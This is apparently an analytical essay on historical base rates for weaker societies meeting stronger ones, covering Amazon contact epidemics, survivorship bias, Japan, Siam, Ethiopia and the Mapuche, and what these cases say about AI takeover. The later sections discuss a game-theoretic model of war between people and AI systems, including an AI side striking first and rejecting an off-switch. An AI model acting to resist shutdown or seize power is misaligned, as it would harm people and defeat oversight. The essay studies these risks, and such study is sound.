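Population counts exist for many first contacts in the Amazon, unlike the smallpox epidemic in Tenochtitlan, where nobody counted the dead. Many small Indigenous societies in the Amazon did not make peace with outsiders until the twentieth century, when missionaries, officials and anthropologists often recorded a village's population before and after contact. There are enough of these cases to calculate averages.

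### What the censuses show

Hamilton, Walker and Kesler (2014), in *Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America*, studied 238 contacted Indigenous societies in Brazil, using population counts published by the Instituto Socioambiental, a Brazilian non-governmental organisation. They dated contact from the start of sustained peaceful relations with missionaries, government workers or other Brazilians. By then, many societies had spent decades fighting outsiders or catching their diseases.

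Only 24 societies had a count at contact and enough later counts to follow them over the next twenty years. Their median size at contact was 189 people, and they shrank by an average of 43%, reaching their lowest counts an average of about nine years after contact. Most societies then recovered quickly. About 85% of the surviving populations grew over the recorded period after contact, most of them by 3% or 4% a year, which is among the fastest growth known in any human population. Some of this growth came from taking in people from other groups rather than from births.

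The 43% figure leaves out losses before peaceful contact. For 22 societies, Hamilton and colleagues found earlier population estimates, made on average 45 years before contact, when the populations were 5.5 times as large as at contact. At that rate, a society of 550 people would have had 100 left when peaceful contact began, and 57 after a further fall of 43%. It would have lost about 90% of its people, most of them before the recorded date of contact. This is a rough illustration, since the two averages come from different sets of societies. But the earlier losses may explain why the same paper reports a mean fall of 43% and also states that the vast majority of surviving societies lost more than 80%.

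### How deadly the epidemics were

*Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia* (Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill, 2015) collects reports of 117 epidemics that killed more than 11,000 people in 59 societies between 1875 and 2008. The median epidemic struck a population of 180 and killed 18% of it, or 32 people. The death rate ranged from 0.2% to 97%. Measles, influenza and malaria made up three quarters of the recorded causes.

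Measles cannot persist in a village of 180 people. It infects almost everyone within weeks, then disappears, often for decades, because there is no one left to infect. When it returns, most of those who became immune last time have died. Adults and children then fall ill together, leaving few people well enough to find food or care for the sick. Some researchers also think that low genetic diversity made Native Americans more vulnerable. Walker and colleagues could not test this, but they noted that survival improved quickly during the century, which suggests that immunity, health care and living conditions mattered a great deal.

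The 18% figure applies to a single epidemic, and a society could suffer several. Outbreaks in the same society were about seven years apart on average, and most struck soon after contact. The mean death rate was 25%, higher than the median because a few epidemics were extremely deadly. If nobody were born in between, two epidemics that each killed 25% would reduce a population by about 44%, close to the average fall in the census data.

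Epidemics became less deadly over the century. Walker and colleagues' statistical model estimates a death rate of 24% for a contact in 1963 and 10% for one in 2015. Death rates also fell with time since contact, regardless of the calendar year. But the recent evidence is thin, because only four of the epidemics happened after 2000, and two of those were hepatitis outbreaks, probably of a type that kills few people. Walker and colleagues also name three contacts that killed many people but were too poorly documented to include: those with the Zuruahã in 1978, the Zo'é in 1982 and the Ayoreo in 2008.

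This decline is compatible with the census study, in which Hamilton and colleagues found that the year of contact had no significant effect on how fast populations grew. They measured growth after the crash, while the epidemic study measured deaths during it. Suppose outsiders reach one village of 200 people in 1950 and another in 1990, and epidemics reduce the first to 100 people and the second to 180. Even if both then grow by 4% a year, the 1990 village is back to 200 in under three years, while the 1950 village needs almost eighteen.

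Equal growth rates are plausible because epidemics tend to kill infants and old people, so most survivors are of childbearing age, whether the epidemic came in 1950 or 1990. Hamilton and colleagues also caution that health care may have helped populations recover in ways they could not detect in their data.

### The societies missing from the record

The census figures do not give the odds of survival for a newly contacted society, because census series exist only for societies that survived. A people that died out in 1910, for example, is missing from the later averages, which are therefore too high.

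In a hypothetical example, four of ten societies of 200 people each die out after contact, while the other six lose half their members and then start to grow. Fifty years later, a researcher finds census records for only the six survivors. She calculates a mean population loss of 50% and sees a recovery in every case. In fact, 1,400 of the original 2,000 people died, or 70%. If she used the rule of succession to estimate the chance that the next society will die out, she would get 1/8, or about 13%, from the six survivors, but 5/12, or about 42%, from all ten cases.

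This is a milder form of the observation selection effect that arises when a disaster would leave nobody to record it. In the Amazon, other people remained who could have recorded what happened to a lost society, but often nobody did.

The same gap affects estimates of how small a society can become and still recover. Hamilton and colleagues took the lowest count for each of 128 societies and found a median of 108 people. A few societies had recovered from fewer than ten. They concluded that a viable population needs on the order of 100 people, but they had no list of societies that fell to 108 and then disappeared. In their computer simulations, the risk of extinction within a century was 98% for a group of two and close to zero for a group of more than 500. These simulations used the death rates of societies that had survived contact, so they probably understate the risk.

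Hamilton and colleagues write that about 75% of known societies became extinct after colonisation and that more than 95% of the population was lost. Motherboard, a technology news site, took this to mean that three quarters of the 238 contacted societies had died out, but those 238 are the survivors. The paper is unclear about what the 75% covers. In the introduction, the figure refers to the colonisation of Brazil in the sixteenth century, and in the discussion, to the Brazilian Amazon. Hamilton and colleagues did not calculate either percentage from their censuses, and they cite no specific source for them.

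Both figures probably derive from broad estimates for the whole of Brazil. According to *COVID-19 and Brazilian Indigenous Populations*, about 3 million people in more than a thousand ethnic groups lived there in 1500, and only about 70,000 remained in 1957. The *World Directory of Minorities and Indigenous Peoples* estimates that there were up to 1,000 tribes before colonisation. If 238 of 1,000 societies survived, 76% were lost, and a fall from 3 million people to 70,000 is a loss of about 98%. These percentages are close to the figures in the paper, which may still have been calculated differently. Nobody made a list of Brazil's peoples in 1500, so the 75% figure is much less certain than the death counts from twentieth-century villages.

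Genetic evidence also points to a large fall in population. Geneticists can estimate a group's effective population size, which is roughly the number of people having children that would account for its genetic variation. *Population Histories and Genomic Diversity of South American Natives* puts the average fall in effective population size at about 90% over the last twenty generations in the Native American groups studied. For speakers of Tupi languages, many of whom lived on the Brazilian coast, the estimate is 99%. These estimates don't depend on colonial records, though they don't measure the total number of people.

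Even the 1957 count of Indigenous people in Brazil was partly guesswork. According to Melatti (2004), in *População Indígena*, the anthropologist Darcy Ribeiro sorted 143 Indigenous groups into size classes and estimated a total of 68,100 to 99,700 people. He had no information on 33 of the groups, so he assumed that each had 500 people. These assumed people make up between a sixth and a quarter of his total. He also listed the Warekena as extinct, but 491 of them were living in Brazil in 2000. Ribeiro (1990), in *Perspectivas Etnológicas para Arqueólogos (1957-1988)*, reports that Darcy Ribeiro had started from a list of 230 tribes in 1900. The fall to 143 implies that 38% of the tribes disappeared in 57 years, but a few of them may have survived, as the Warekena did.

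The ethnographer Curt Nimuendajú's 1944 map gives a better idea of what the census records leave out, because it marks both living and extinct groups. Barsanetti and Ferreira (2024), in *Historical Occupation and Modern Deforestation*, counted 599 entries on it for groups in the Brazilian Amazon after 1800. Nimuendajú marked 130 of them, or 22%, as extinct. He used about ten sources for the average entry but fewer than five for the average extinct one. Extinct groups left fewer records, so some probably left none and are missing from his map.

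When Nimuendajú called a group "extinct", he could mean that it had stopped living as a separate community, even if its members or their children were still alive. Anyone estimating a base rate from this history therefore has to specify whether they are counting every community that ended or only those in which everyone died.

### Disease, violence and unequal power

Barsanetti and Ferreira also searched historical sources for the causes of the 130 extinctions. They linked 33% to assimilation, 28% to violence and 11% to disease, with some overlap, and could find no likely cause for many of the others. They suspect violence and disease caused many of the unexplained extinctions. Missionaries and officials kept records of their attempts to settle and convert people, but slave raiders had reason to hide what they did, and many epidemics happened where no outsider was present to record them.

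Infection can spread without a stronger party that wants to do harm. Measles can pass from village to village and reach people who have never met an outsider, and a kind missionary can carry influenza as easily as a soldier. Violence and enslavement, by contrast, depend on someone who wants land or labour and has the power to take it. During the rubber boom of the late nineteenth century, outsiders enslaved, displaced or massacred whole communities, and most peoples survived as distinct groups by fleeing deeper into the forest, as Mongabay's *Indigenous communities in the Amazon jungle fight for full recognition* (2024) describes. Barsanetti and Ferreira cite the Ararawa, who disappeared after raids by Brazilian and Peruvian rubber tappers. Indigenous peoples sometimes destroyed one another too. Nimuendajú wrote that the Juruna had wiped out a rival people, the Arupay, in a war.

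These causes often worked together. In the late eighteenth century, Portuguese soldiers controlled settlements that mixed people from several Indigenous groups in what is now the Brazilian state of Roraima, according to *Afro-Indigenous Cosmographies of Mobility*. Epidemics killed many of the residents, and the survivors rebelled against forced labour and fled. Losing land can have similar effects, because people forced to leave their gardens and hunting grounds may go hungry or move closer to sources of infection. Records that list measles as the cause of death may omit the conditions that made it so deadly.

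In almost all these contacts, the outsiders came from a society with vastly more people, wealth and weapons, yet the share of the contacted population that died in an epidemic ranged from almost none to almost all. The gap in technology and wealth probably widened over the twentieth century while death rates fell, so the gap alone cannot explain how many people died. It allowed outsiders to seize land and workers, but it also gave some of them antibiotics and vaccines to offer. Much depended on what the outsiders wanted and how long they stayed to help.

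The experience of Kim Hill, an anthropologist who worked on the epidemic study, is not a systematic sample, but it is good evidence that care can prevent many of the deaths from contact. In 1978, missionaries and anthropologists treated a newly contacted band of 25 Ache people in Paraguay with antibiotics and brought food to the sick, and only one person died as a result of the contact. A missionary family joined another Ache group of 35 in 1979 and stayed, and no one in that group died from contact. Among the Yora of Peru, missionaries provided good care for up to six months, then left on furlough, and dozens of people died within weeks. The Yora were no weaker relative to Peru than before the missionaries left, but they had lost the people who cared for the sick.

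### The dispute over planned contact

At least 50 Indigenous groups in lowland South America still live in isolation. Brazil's Indigenous affairs agency, FUNAI, used to seek out such groups but changed its policy after many people died. Since 1987 it has tried to protect their land without approaching them, except in emergencies.

Robert Walker and Hill challenged this approach in *Protecting isolated tribes*, a 2015 editorial in Science. They argued that governments should plan contacts because loggers, miners and drug smugglers would otherwise make them by accident. Arizona State University's *Controlled contact key to protecting isolated tribes* says that medical staff and interpreters should stay for at least a year.

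In *Are Isolated Indigenous Populations Headed toward Extinction?*, Walker, Kesler and Hill (2016) used satellite images to measure the clearings that eight isolated groups made for houses and gardens over 10 to 14 years. One group, of about 400 people, was growing substantially. They estimated that the other seven each had fewer than 120 people and were not growing much, and they considered all seven critically endangered. They argued that peaceful contact need not be devastating if a team brings vaccines, medicine and food and keeps treating people for long enough.

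Walker, Kesler and Hill recommended leaving a growing population alone and watching it from a distance. They recommended contact with a population that is not growing, but only if the government could organise it well. If it could not, they recommended strengthening protection of the population's land and preparing a better plan. They also wanted governments to secure legal land rights immediately after a contact.

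The satellite evidence is weaker than the question in the paper's title suggests. A group whose gardens stay the same size may be stable, and the paper acknowledges that its method would underestimate the size of a group that had turned from farming to hunting and gathering. The paper also cites the finding that populations were more than five times larger before contact as evidence that isolation is dangerous. But those losses came while outsiders were entering the land, often violently. They show that isolation fails to protect people whose land nobody defends, but they are little evidence of how isolated people fare when their land is defended.

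FUNAI's experts rejected the proposal in an open letter in 2016. As Jo Griffin reported for the Thomson Reuters Foundation, the 18 signatories wrote that "there is never absolute control in contact situations". They pointed to the heavy losses that followed Brazil's contacts in the 1970s and 1980s, and to isolated populations that had grown in several areas under the existing policy. They also argued that forcing contact would violate people's right to decide how to live.

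Forest Peoples Programme's *Controlled contact or leave them alone?* questions whether governments can be trusted to carry out controlled contact. Peru set aside a reserve for isolated peoples, then opened about a third of it to gas extraction. A state that breaks its promise to keep companies out may also fail to provide doctors for years, and contact could give companies easier access to the land. Forest Peoples Programme accepts Walker and Hill's warning that these peoples have little chance of survival unless protection improves greatly. It proposes defending their land, improving public health nearby and training emergency medical teams for any group that chooses to make contact.

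Isolated peoples also suffer harm. *Isolados e ilhados*, by Arisi and Milanez, describes violent deaths among two peoples of the Javari valley, the Korubo, whom Brazil classed as isolated, and the Matis, whom it classed as recently contacted. In 2014, members of a group of about 40 people came out of the forest in Acre, probably after fleeing drug smugglers in Peru. Early reports mentioned respiratory infections, but the Brazilian government said that nobody had died. Medical teams have to be ready for contacts like this whichever policy a government prefers.

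The two sides also disagree about what isolated people want. Walker, Kesler and Hill report that everyone they interviewed after contact said people had stayed isolated mostly out of fear of being killed or enslaved, and had wanted steel tools, trade and new ideas. This testimony is useful, but it comes only from people who survived contact. The Independent's *Forced contact with Amazon people would be 'genocide', tribe warns* reports that some Indigenous people who have been through contact oppose forcing it on others. People who still refuse contact cannot be interviewed, although some make their wishes fairly plain. The one group that was clearly growing was also the only one Walker, Kesler and Hill knew of whose members came out to shoot arrows at passing aircraft.

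## Societies that met stronger powers and stayed independent

Japan's rulers, like the isolated peoples of the Amazon, tried to keep outsiders away. For more than two centuries the only Europeans they traded with were the Dutch, whom they confined to a small island in Nagasaki harbour. In July 1853, Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy brought four warships into the bay south of Edo (now Tokyo) with a letter asking Japan to open its ports. Japan avoided conquest, as did Siam (now Thailand) and, for a long time, Ethiopia and the Mapuche of southern Chile. All four gave something up, and two later lost their independence, Ethiopia for five years and the Mapuche permanently.

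### Japan after 1853

Perry's advantage over Japan was very large at sea and much smaller on land. He had steamships and guns that fired explosive shells, while Japan's government had long banned building ocean-going ships. His squadron could have cut off much of Edo's food, which came by water. But with only about a thousand men, he could not have occupied a country of some 30 million people.

The Japanese government knew roughly how much damage a war would do. It had followed Britain's defeat of China in the Opium War of 1839 to 1842, and the Dutch had warned it that Perry was coming. When Perry returned with a larger squadron in 1854, the government agreed to open two ports. In 1858 it signed treaties with the United States and four European powers. The treaties opened more ports, limited the duties Japan could charge on imports, and let foreign consuls try their own citizens for crimes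 committed in Japan. Two powerful domains, Satsuma and Chōshū, clashed with the foreigners in the 1860s, and Western warships shelled both. The two domains then bought Western weapons and led the revolt that overthrew the old government in 1868.

The new leaders conscripted an army, hired foreign engineers and sent students abroad. In 1894 Britain agreed to give up its consular courts, and in 1911 Japan regained full control of its tariffs. Japan had about forty years to adapt, partly because the strongest powers were busy elsewhere. The Crimean War began a few months after Perry's first visit, and the American Civil War followed in 1861. Rivalry between these powers also helped Japan. When a Russian crew landed on the island of Tsushima in 1861 and began to build a base, Britain sent warships and pressed them to leave.

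Japan's success harmed its neighbours. Japan took Taiwan in 1895 and annexed Korea in 1910, so a list of weaker parties that includes Japan should also include Korea.

### Siam after the Bowring Treaty

King Mongkut of Siam came to the throne in 1851, a year before Britain defeated neighbouring Burma for the second time. When John Bowring, the governor of Hong Kong, asked for a trade treaty in 1855, Mongkut's government agreed to one within weeks. It limited import duties to 3%, ended most of the royal trading monopolies and put British subjects under the authority of their own consul. Siam could not realistically have beaten Britain in a war. But Britain mainly wanted trade, and the treaty let it trade without the expense of governing Siam.

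France became the greater danger. It took control of southern Vietnam and Cambodia in the 1860s and then pushed west. In 1893 two French gunboats forced their way past the forts at the mouth of the Chao Phraya river and anchored at Bangkok. Siam then gave up its claim to the Lao lands east of the Mekong. In 1896 Britain and France agreed to keep their armies out of the central river valley, since each preferred a weak Siam there to a powerful rival. The agreement did not cover the edges of the kingdom, and Siam ceded more land to France in 1904 and 1907, and four Malay states to Britain in 1909.

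Mongkut's son Chulalongkorn used these decades to build a salaried civil service, a standing army and railways. Siamese schoolbooks came to present the lost land as a sacrifice that saved the country. The historian Thongchai Winichakul disputes this in *Siam Mapped* (1994). He argues that much of the land belonged to small states that paid tribute to more than one overlord, and that Siam competed with France to absorb them. On his account, those small states were the real losers. They also met stronger powers, but lists of such societies seldom include them.

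### Ethiopia in 1896 and 1936

Italy tried to make Ethiopia a protectorate first by treaty and then by war. The Italian text of the 1889 Treaty of Wuchale required Ethiopia to conduct its foreign relations through Italy, while the Amharic text only allowed it to. Emperor Menelik II rejected the Italian reading and prepared to fight.

Italy was far richer than Ethiopia and had factories that made modern weapons, but it sent only a small part of its strength to Africa. At Adwa, on 1 March 1896, fewer than 20,000 soldiers on the Italian side, many of them Eritrean, met an Ethiopian army of perhaps 100,000. Most of the Ethiopians had rifles, because Emperor Menelik had spent years buying arms. Some came from Italy, and many came through French territory on the coast, which France allowed because it was glad to see an ally of Germany fail. The Ethiopians destroyed the Italian force, and Italy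 recognised their independence that October. Menelik let Italy keep Eritrea.

Forty years later the military gap had widened. Benito Mussolini invaded in October 1935 with aircraft, mustard gas and several hundred thousand soldiers, and Ethiopia had hardly any aircraft. This time rivalry among the stronger powers gave Ethiopia little protection. Britain and France wanted Italy's help against Germany, so the League of Nations imposed sanctions that left out oil, and Britain kept the Suez Canal open to Italian ships. Addis Ababa fell in May 1936. Ethiopian guerrillas kept fighting in the countryside, but Emperor Haile Selassie returned to his capital only in May 1941, after Italy had joined the Second World War and British-led forces had attacked its colonies.

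### The Mapuche and two frontiers

The Mapuche resisted longer than any of the others. In 1553 they killed Pedro de Valdivia, the Spanish governor of Chile, in a campaign led by Lautaro, who had learned Spanish methods as Valdivia's servant. They killed another governor in 1598 and within a few years had driven the Spaniards from their towns south of the Biobío river. Spain accepted the river as a frontier at a meeting at Quillín in 1641.

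The Spaniards fought the Mapuche with steel, guns and horses, as they had fought in Mexico and Peru. But the Mapuche soon bred horses and fought on them, and they had no emperor for an invader to seize. Epidemics killed many Mapuche too, which counts against explaining the Spanish conquests by disease alone. Their land also offered Spain far less wealth than Peru did to repay the cost of a long war.

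The frontier lasted, with interruptions, until after Chile became independent of Spain. In the 1860s the Chilean army began to push lines of forts south, and railways, the telegraph and repeating rifles made each advance easier than the last. The Mapuche rose together in November 1881, when forts already stood across much of their land, and by 1883 Chile had occupied all of it. Rivalry between Chile and Argentina made the Mapuche's position worse, because both countries claimed Patagonia and each feared that the other would take it first. Argentina was attacking Indigenous peoples east of the Andes in the same years, so the Mapuche could no longer take refuge there. Chile later confined the Mapuche to reserves that covered roughly a twentieth of their former land.

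### Selection on the outcome

Time to adapt and rivals to play off against each other do not by themselves explain why some weaker societies stayed independent, since Burma had a good deal of both and still fell. King Mindon, who reigned from 1853 to 1878, built factories, bought steamships and sent students to Europe, and his successor looked to France for support. Britain seized the rest of the kingdom in 1885, partly because it feared French influence, although rivalry between the same two powers protected neighbouring Siam.

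Studying only the societies that stayed independent cannot show why they did. Geddes (1990) explains in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* why choosing cases by their outcome misleads political scientists. A researcher who looks only at two successful countries can find out what they have in common, but not whether unsuccessful countries have it too, so she cannot tell a cause from a coincidence.

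Geddes tested this on a popular claim that developing countries grow faster when their governments control workers. Scholars had based the claim on Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which had all grown quickly and restrained their unions. Geddes scored developing countries from 1, for free unions and legal strikes, to 4, for severe repression, and compared the scores with growth in income per person from 1960 to 1982. In a sample of East Asian countries, repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. In a much wider sample it accounted for 7%, and the more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly. The East Asian sample was misleading because the whole region had grown unusually fast, so choosing cases by region came close to choosing them by result. Choosing Iberian expeditions of the early sixteenth century may mislead in a similar way.

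Geddes also examined Theda Skocpol's *States and Social Revolutions*, which draws mainly on France, Russia and China to argue that military pressure from abroad helps to set off revolutions. She took nine Latin American countries whose villages and landowners fitted Skocpol's theory, and looked for wars in which a country was defeated and also invaded or stripped of territory. Of the eight such defeats, only Bolivia's was followed by a revolution within twenty years. Mexico and Nicaragua had revolutions without a recent defeat.

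Sekhon, in *Quality Meets Quantity*, shows that whether these figures damage Skocpol's argument depends on what she was claiming. They refute the claim that defeat always brings revolution, but support the claim that defeat makes revolution more likely. One defeat in eight, or 12.5%, led to a revolution. The nine countries had about 72 twenty-year periods between 1825 and 1985, and there were two revolutions in the roughly 64 periods that did not follow a defeat, or about 3%. With three revolutions in all, the difference could easily be chance. Sekhon still accepts Geddes's criticism of how Skocpol chose her cases, because Skocpol never supplied the figures needed for the comparison.

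A historian of conquest needs the same comparison, between how often weaker societies fell when the gap in power was large and how often they fell when it was small. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in qualitative research, argues that the bias should concern even scholars who do not want to generalise. A historian who writes only about Mexico and says that steel weapons decided the war is still claiming that it would have gone differently without them, and needs other cases to support that claim.

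Adding a few survivors does not solve the problem of inferring causes from a handful of cases. Lieberson, in *Small N's and big conclusions*, lists the assumptions this requires, and the encounters violate all of them. A cause must always produce its effect, but rivalry did not always protect the weaker side. There must be no measurement errors, but historians can reasonably disagree about whether Ethiopia "stayed independent". The outcome must have a single cause, but Menelik won at Adwa with both rifles and numbers. Causes must not change one another's effects, but time helped the Japanese, whose government used it to catch up, more than it helped the Mapuche, whose opponent was growing faster.

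### Miller's catalogue of precedents

The example of the Normans comes from *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an unusually broad collection of precedents for AI catastrophe that the economist James Miller published in 2026. It sorts dozens of cases under thirteen ways a superintelligence could go wrong, including takeover by a stronger party, hired protectors who turn on their employer, targets that people learn to game, and systems that become too deeply embedded to switch off.

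Miller's stated aim is reasonable. Since no superintelligence has existed, people can easily dismiss worries about it as fearmongering, and he wants to show that the worries extend patterns that have already done serious harm. He says AI will not repeat any of the cases exactly. He needs to show only that each pattern has occurred, so he may pick his cases by hand. For example, the Praetorian Guard, the Roman emperor's household troops, murdered Pertinax and then auctioned his throne, which shows that hired guards can take power from the person who pays them. Geddes also defends studying hand-picked cases to learn how something happens and to find causes worth testing.

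Some of Miller's conclusions need more support than his precedents provide. He writes that people are entering roles "that history has already shown to be fatally exposed", and that revolutionary movements "almost always" find that their most urgent task is to grab power. Those are claims about base rates, but Miller pairs each risk only with precedents in which the pattern caused serious harm, and his essay describes no search for cases that went the other way.

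Such cases are easy to find. Gurkha soldiers from Nepal have served Britain since 1815 and have never tried to take it over. Hundreds of Swiss Guards died defending Louis XVI's palace in 1792. Miller's account of how European states divided Africa leaves out Ethiopia.

Miller's catalogue already includes two of the missing counterexamples, under other headings. He cites Meiji Japan as a case of heirs undoing a parent's project, because the new government embraced the foreign technology that the previous emperor had resisted. He does not discuss how that reversal helped keep Japan independent. He presents the late Ottoman Empire as a failing system that other states dared not let collapse, and notes that it survived because each great power preferred a weak empire to a rival's gain. Siam survived for much the same reason. Japan and the Ottoman Empire are evidence against the claim in Miller's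 section on takeover that the weaker party usually loses all say over its future.

Miller says he wrote the essay with extensive help from AI. This affects how much weight the number of his examples should carry, though it is no reason to doubt any particular one. Someone using AI can find many examples of treacherous mercenaries in an afternoon, and could find examples of loyal ones just as quickly.

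### What seven cases give

The three campaigns Kokotajlo discusses all count as takeovers if Albuquerque's incomplete success counts as one. The rule of succession then puts the chance that the next encounter also ends in takeover at (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 80%. If we add Japan, Siam, Ethiopia and the Mapuche and count all four as survivals, the estimate falls to (3 + 1)/(7 + 2), or 44%.

Both figures are very uncertain. Under the rule's assumptions, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying between roughly 16% and 76% after the seven cases, and between roughly 40% and 99% after the first three. (The first range is the middle 95% of a beta distribution with parameters 4 and 5.) Seven cases are too few to show whether takeover is unusual, as it would be at a rate of 16%, or normal, as it would be at 76%.

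The result also depends on when the period studied ends. The Mapuche eventually lost their independence, and counting that as a takeover gives 5/9, or 56%. Counting the Italian occupation of Ethiopia as well gives 6/9, or 67%. A historian writing in 1938 would have judged Ethiopian independence differently from one writing in 1930. Geddes found the same problem in an essay by the economist Albert Hirschman, who studied inflation in Chile up to 1961 and suggested that countries eventually learn to control it. Chilean inflation had just fallen to 10%, but it soon rose again.

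The choice of cases matters even more. Burma, Vietnam, the Zulu kingdom and the Mahdist state in Sudan all fought British or French armies in the late nineteenth century and lost. Replacing the four survivors with these cases gives seven takeovers in seven cases, which raises the rule's estimate from 44% to 8/9, or 89%. Neither set of four was chosen at random. People cite the conquests because they were conquests, and people who want to answer them cite Japan and Siam because those countries escaped.

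A fairer list would choose cases by a rule that ignores the outcome. For example, it could include every state that existed in Africa in 1880 and record which were still independent in 1914. Historians usually name only Ethiopia and Liberia. In mainland Southeast Asia, only Siam kept its independence. Lists like these would put the rate of takeover far above 44%, which favours the encounter argument. But a few empires did most of the conquering, so the cases are not statistically independent, and the result would describe what industrial empires did to their neighbours over a few decades. Applying that result to AI would still require showing that AI belongs in the same class.

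### Why most conflicts end short of war

Japan and Siam kept their governments mainly by bargaining. The political scientist James Fearon set out a standard theory of such bargains in 1995, and Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies it to AI systems with roughly human abilities. In the theory, two parties dispute resources worth 1. If they fight, the winner takes the resources, but the war destroys a share *d* of them. If one side wins with probability *p*, war is worth p(1 − d) to that side and (1 − p)(1 − d) to the other.

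Suppose the sides are evenly matched and a war would destroy a fifth of the pot. War is then worth 0.4 to each side, or 0.8 in total, so a peaceful division leaves 0.2 to spare. Any split that gives each side more than 0.4 is better for both than fighting. Whatever the odds, the amount to spare equals *d*, the share that war would destroy. Goldstein therefore argues that a conflict of interest between people and AI systems is not enough to predict a war, since most conflicts do not end in one.

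A settlement that avoids war can still leave the weaker side with very little, and surrender is one such settlement. If the stronger side would win a war 95% of the time and the war would destroy a tenth of what is at stake, the stronger side will insist on at least 85.5% of the total. The weaker side would accept as little as 4.5% and can hope for 14.5% at most. Siam's treaties fit this description. Siam did very little fighting, but it gave up land and powers over tariffs and courts.

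Bargaining can fail if the two sides disagree about who would win a war. If each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, and war would destroy a fifth of what they are disputing, each will want at least 56% of it, so no division can satisfy both. Something like this happened before Adwa, when Italian leaders badly underestimated Menelik. Japan's government had a fairly accurate idea of what Western fleets could do, and it settled with the Western powers.

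Goldstein expects people and AI systems to disagree about who would win a war more than human enemies usually do. Scores on tests of AI ability are a poor guide to the outcome, and there has been no earlier war between the two to judge from. People who think of AI as a tool may also assume that they cannot lose. He also thinks a war would be hard to limit. Human enemies often respect boundaries that both can recognise, such as a coastline or the line between soldiers and civilians, partly because each fears retaliation. An AI side might have no civilians or cities that people could offer to spare.

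### When the power gap keeps growing

A bargain also has to last, which is difficult when one side is gaining strength. Goldstein describes two rounds of bargaining in which the winner of a war in the first round also takes what is at stake in the second. Suppose each round's pot is worth 1, war would destroy a tenth of each pot, and people would win a war against AI systems 80% of the time now but only 10% of the time later. Fighting now is worth 0.72 per round to people, or 1.44 in total. If they wait, the AI side can insist on 0.81 of the second pot, which leaves them at most 0.19. Even if the AI side gave up the whole first pot to keep the peace, people would get at most 1.19. They do better to attack at once, although the two sides would have more to share without a war. The AI side may foresee this and strike first.

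A deal is possible if the shift is smaller. If people's chance of winning fell only from 80% to 60%, they could count on at least 0.54 in the second round, and a large enough share of the first pot would make peace worth more to them than the 1.44 they expect from war. Goldstein cites a later paper in which Fearon finds that rational parties may be able to keep bargaining through a gradual shift in power. Goldstein fears that AI will shift power suddenly, because new abilities have appeared abruptly as developers trained larger models, and because AI systems may come to improve themselves. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of the abrupt gains came from how researchers scored the tests, which weakens the first reason but not the second.

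Some concessions would change the balance of power. An AI system would lose power if it accepted an off-switch, as would people if they let a system improve itself. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, since allowing even a little of it would shift some power to the system. The Mapuche faced the same difficulty as Chile advanced, because each fort they failed to remove made the next one easier to build.

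The four encounters mostly fit this account of unstable bargains. Japan's terms improved as the gap closed, while Siam gave up land in exchange for later settlements. Spain respected the Biobío frontier while conquest wasn't worth the effort, and Chile crossed it once conquest had become easy. Italy kept the peace it made in 1896 for almost forty years, then broke it when it had much better weapons and the other powers had reasons not to stop it.

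Goldstein says the theory does not apply to people stepping on anthills, because the cost of a conflict to the stronger side shrinks as its advantage grows. In the formula, *p* approaches 1 and *d* approaches 0, so the stronger side can demand almost everything and loses almost nothing by fighting for it. The theory gives some reason to expect peace with AI systems of about human strength, if both sides agree about the odds and can trust the terms, but not with a superintelligence, which is the subject of the encounter argument.

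Several of Goldstein's proposals therefore aim to keep the gap from opening, or to give AI systems a reason to keep the peace. He suggests limiting how fast AI abilities grow, restricting the use of AI to improve AI, and building systems with varied designs, which might find it harder to act together. Varied systems could put people in a position like Siam's between Britain and France, or equally like that of the Mapuche between Chile and Argentina. He also proposes giving AI systems property and contract rights so that they gain from trade with people. Trade helped Siam in 1855 because Britain could buy what it wanted without ruling the country. A superintelligence would have that reason for restraint only while people could supply something it could not get more cheaply by itself.

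## Humans and other species

The encounters described so far were all between human societies. A superintelligence might be much further ahead of people than Britain was of Siam, so several AI researchers compare its arrival with what humans did to other animals. Animals could not sign treaties or buy rifles from a rival power, and many species now survive only where people leave them habitat.

Stuart Russell made the best-known comparison in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Millions of years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas also gave rise, by accident, to the lineage that became human. Russell writes that gorillas now have "essentially no future" beyond what people allow them (quoted in a Cato Institute review). His "gorilla problem" is whether people could keep their "supremacy and autonomy" alongside much more intelligent machines (the passage appears in Transpolitica's *The Control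 Problem*).

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, objects that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, answers that chimpanzees probably beat people at short-term memory, which has not protected them. Experiments had already found by 2010 that people who practise the memory task can match the chimpanzees, but Russell's reply still holds because a species can lose its independence without being worse at everything.

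Geoffrey Hinton raises the same worry by asking for counterexamples. On BBC radio in December 2024, he asked how many examples people knew of "a more intelligent thing being controlled by a less intelligent thing". He said there were very few and offered one, a mother and her baby, according to a Guardian report that Common Dreams (2025) reproduced. *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* reports that the podcast host Alex Kantrowitz answered "Zero" when Hinton asked him the question in 2026. Hinton also put the chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years at 10% to 20%, according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity*.

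### Extinctions after people arrived

Fifty thousand years ago, the continents had more than 150 genera (groups of closely related species) of animals weighing over 44 kg, most of them mammals. Anthony Barnosky and colleagues reported in Science in 2004 that at least 97 of these genera had died out by 10,000 years ago. Australia lost 88% of its large mammal genera, South America 83% and North America 72%. Africa, where animals had lived alongside humans and their ancestors for far longer, lost only about a fifth.

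Scientists have argued for decades about whether people or climate caused these losses. In 2014 Christopher Sandom and colleagues mapped 177 species of large mammal that disappeared between 132,000 and 1,000 years ago. The losses were heaviest where no earlier human relatives had lived, and climate had at most a weak effect, confined to Eurasia. In 2020 Tobias Andermann and colleagues found that human population size predicted mammal extinctions over the past 126,000 years with 96% accuracy, while their climate measures did no better than chance. Human numbers and extinctions both rose over the period, however, which makes that fit less decisive.

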